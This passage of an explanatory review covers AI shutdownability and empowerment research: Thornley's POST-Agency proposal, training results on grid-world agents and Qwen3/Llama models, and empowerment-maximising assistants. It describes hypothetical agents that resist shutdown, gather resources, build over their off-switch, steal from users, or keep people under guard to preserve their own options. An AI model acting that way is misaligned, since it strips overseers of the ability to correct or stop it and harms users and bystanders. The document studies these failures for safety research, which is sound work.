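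*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run is everything that happens until shutdown. For example, an agent might prefer making ten paperclips in an hour to making five in an hour. But it would have no preference between an hour-long run and a two-hour run, whatever happened in them, and would choose between them at random.

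This differs from valuing the two runs equally, because an agent that valued them equally would prefer the longer run if that run became slightly better. Thornley compares the agent to someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream. That person may still choose at random after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, despite always preferring mint with chips to plain mint. The theorems about shutdown assume that an agent can rank any two outcomes, so they don't apply to an agent with such gaps in its preferences.

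An agent can rarely choose exactly how long it will run, but it can make an early shutdown more or less likely. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, an agent with these preferences will never accept a worse result at every possible length in order to change how likely each length is. In his example, an agent that wants paperclips can either allow shutdown or give up one paperclip to resist it.

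| | Paperclips if shutdown comes after one step | Paperclips if it comes after two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average will resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the results within each column and allows shutdown because doing so is better in both. It behaves like a person who is certain that they cannot affect when they will die.

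*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* tested a way of training such preferences in simple agents, and Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to neural networks. The agents collect coins in grid worlds that have a button for delaying shutdown. Each agent plays the same world 32 times, and its reward for a coin is

0.9^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

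Here *i* is the number of the current run, *a* is how many times the agent has already chosen a run of this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, *c* is the value of the coin, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length.

Suppose the agent can choose a long or a short run and has chosen the long one four times in a row. On its fifth run, collecting everything it can earns 0.81 if it chooses the long run again and 1.23 if it chooses the short one. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't alternate. Its best policy is to choose a length at random, with equal chances, and then collect as much as it can.

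In 200 test worlds based on layouts they had not seen in training, the agents chose between lengths fairly randomly, scoring about 0.75 out of a maximum of 1. Compared with ordinary agents, they also collected 11% or 18% more of the coins available in the time they had, depending on the training algorithm. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the randomness kept the agents from fitting the training worlds too closely.

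An updated account, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, gives the latest results, from two small language models trained on 2,048 multiple-choice questions about short and long tasks. In a separate test of 500 questions, the models could make an early shutdown less likely by accepting a lower score at each task length.

| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
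|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Questions on which this was the likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

This is a large improvement, although under Thornley's theory a fully trained agent would never choose to influence shutdown here. Llama became less likely to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length, so it may have learned a cruder rule. Answering questions about shutdown is also much easier than working for hours with access to a real off-switch.

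If the training works, it has a serious drawback, which Thornley illustrates with an agent that earns money for its user. Working honestly earns $1 now and leaves a 99% chance of earning another $100 later. Stealing earns $2 now but leaves only a 1% chance of the $100, because the user will probably shut the agent down. Honest work therefore earns $100 on average, and stealing earns $3. But for any given length of time the agent runs, stealing earns a dollar more, so the agent steals. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to care about the law.

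Thorstad calls losses of this kind a "safety tax". He compares the agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. The reasoning is bad because not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley anticipated this type of objection and argues that such reasoning is a mistake only for someone who cares which outcome happens, whereas his agent doesn't care how long it runs. That defends the agent's consistency, but its user does care, and loses $97 on average.

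The argument about resources also still largely applies under Thornley's proposal. An agent still has a reason to gather money, because extra money can help it make more paperclips however long it runs. It might even prevent shutdown by accident, for instance by building a factory on top of its off-switch because the site was convenient. Thornley recommends having several ways to shut an agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance. He accepts that an agent could build other machines that resist shutdown, but points out that exact copies, which are the easiest to make, would be as indifferent to shutdown as the original.

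### Maximising a person's options

In 2017 Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani suggested empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. A robot would try to preserve a person's empowerment, its own, and the person's influence over the robot. Injuring people or locking them up would reduce what they could do, so the robot would usually avoid both without needing a definition of harm.

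In *AvE* (2020), Du and colleagues applied the idea to an assistant that increases a person's empowerment, meaning their control over their surroundings, instead of trying to guess what they want. This should help with many possible goals and leave people room to make their own choices. The method estimates empowerment by trying random sequences of actions. In 2024 Myers and colleagues instead measured how much a person's actual behaviour influences what happens later, which is easier to learn in larger worlds.

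Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied this approach to language models that help people write code. Their assistant learns to write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make. To create training examples, they use a language model to estimate how likely each next piece of text was in a program that a person wrote. The assistant learns to suggest the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. If the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, multiplying them in turn gives combined probabilities of 0.9, 0.81, 0.65 and 0.06. With a threshold of one eighth, the assistant suggests three pieces and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

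In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to the alternative. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. These results don't show that the participants wanted more options, since an assistant that stops when it is unsure also makes fewer mistakes.

When people already know what they want, having more options may not help them get it. A taxi driver who stops at a junction with six exits gives the passenger many options but doesn't get them to the station. Empowerment also counts trivial options, such as the useless switches in the control panel example. In 2025, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed measuring human power instead by how well people could achieve a wide variety of possible goals. Their measure allows for people's limited rationality and gives extra weight to those with little power. It avoids the problem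 of useless switches, provided that the list of goals is sensible.

An AI that maximises people's power also has a goal, so the derived version of the argument applies to it. It could help people more if it stayed on and controlled more resources. People's ability to switch it off is one of the options it should protect, but if it simply counts options, it might give that one no more weight than the ability to switch off a lamp.

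### Whose options?

Helping one person can take options away from another. Suppose an assistant moves a box out of its user's way and into a neighbour's doorway. The user can now reach 16 places instead of 4, so their empowerment rises from 2 bits to 4. The neighbour can reach 1 place instead of 8, so theirs falls from 3 bits to 0. An assistant that counts only its user's options will move the box, but one that adds up both people's empowerment will leave it alone, because the total would fall from 5 bits to 4. If moving the box let the user reach 64 places, though, the total would rise to 6 bits, and the second assistant would also trap the neighbour. Heitzig and Potham respond to this kind of problem by giving extra weight to people with little power.

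Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, found that such losses are common. They trained assistants to help one person by moving boxes in grid worlds while a bystander pursued other goals. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated worlds.

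The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even in the same layouts, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. The simulated people never changed their behavior in response to the assistant, whereas a real bystander might complain or push the box back. Yang and colleagues point out that attainable utility preservation measures only the agent's own ability to pursue auxiliary goals. Such a penalty could therefore miss a loss that falls entirely on a bystander.

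### Would an option-maximising AI protect people?

Some people hope that the direct version of the argument would work out well for humanity. They argue that an AI that tries to keep as many futures open as possible can't know which discoveries or ways of life will matter later. People keep producing new ideas, inventions and art. If the AI killed or controlled them, it would lose futures it could not have created alone, so it should leave them free and avoid irreversible changes. This would protect people without anyone having to define human values, but only as long as people created more possibilities than they destroyed.

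The argument is wrong to equate the world's possibilities with the AI's own options, because the AI counts only its own. A novel that someone may write next year adds to what could happen in the world, but it gives the AI more options only if the AI can use it. People can also reduce the AI's options by using energy it needs or by switching it off. An agent that counts only its own options can reduce those of others, and the block-building agents usually left agents with other bodies fewer places to go.

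How the AI measures options also matters. Unpredictable people would tend to reduce an agent's empowerment, just as noise does. A maximum occupancy agent with a positive β does value unpredictable results, but it could get them from dice instead of people. Even an agent that valued human creativity in particular might keep a small population under guard, with the means to increase it later, which would preserve most of the agent's options but very few of the people's.

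The hope is more plausible for an agent of the derived kind that still has a lot to learn about achieving its goal. Such an agent could benefit from what people discover, just as Omohundro's chess robot benefits from good opponents. In one of Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent with the penalty avoided bumping into a person because that would have changed what it could achieve later. But these reasons protect people only while people are useful to the agent or removing them would set it back.

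A programmer could instead tell the AI to count everyone's options. People would then have some protection because the programmer had included them in the score, but the programmer would still have to decide how to weigh one person's options against another's.
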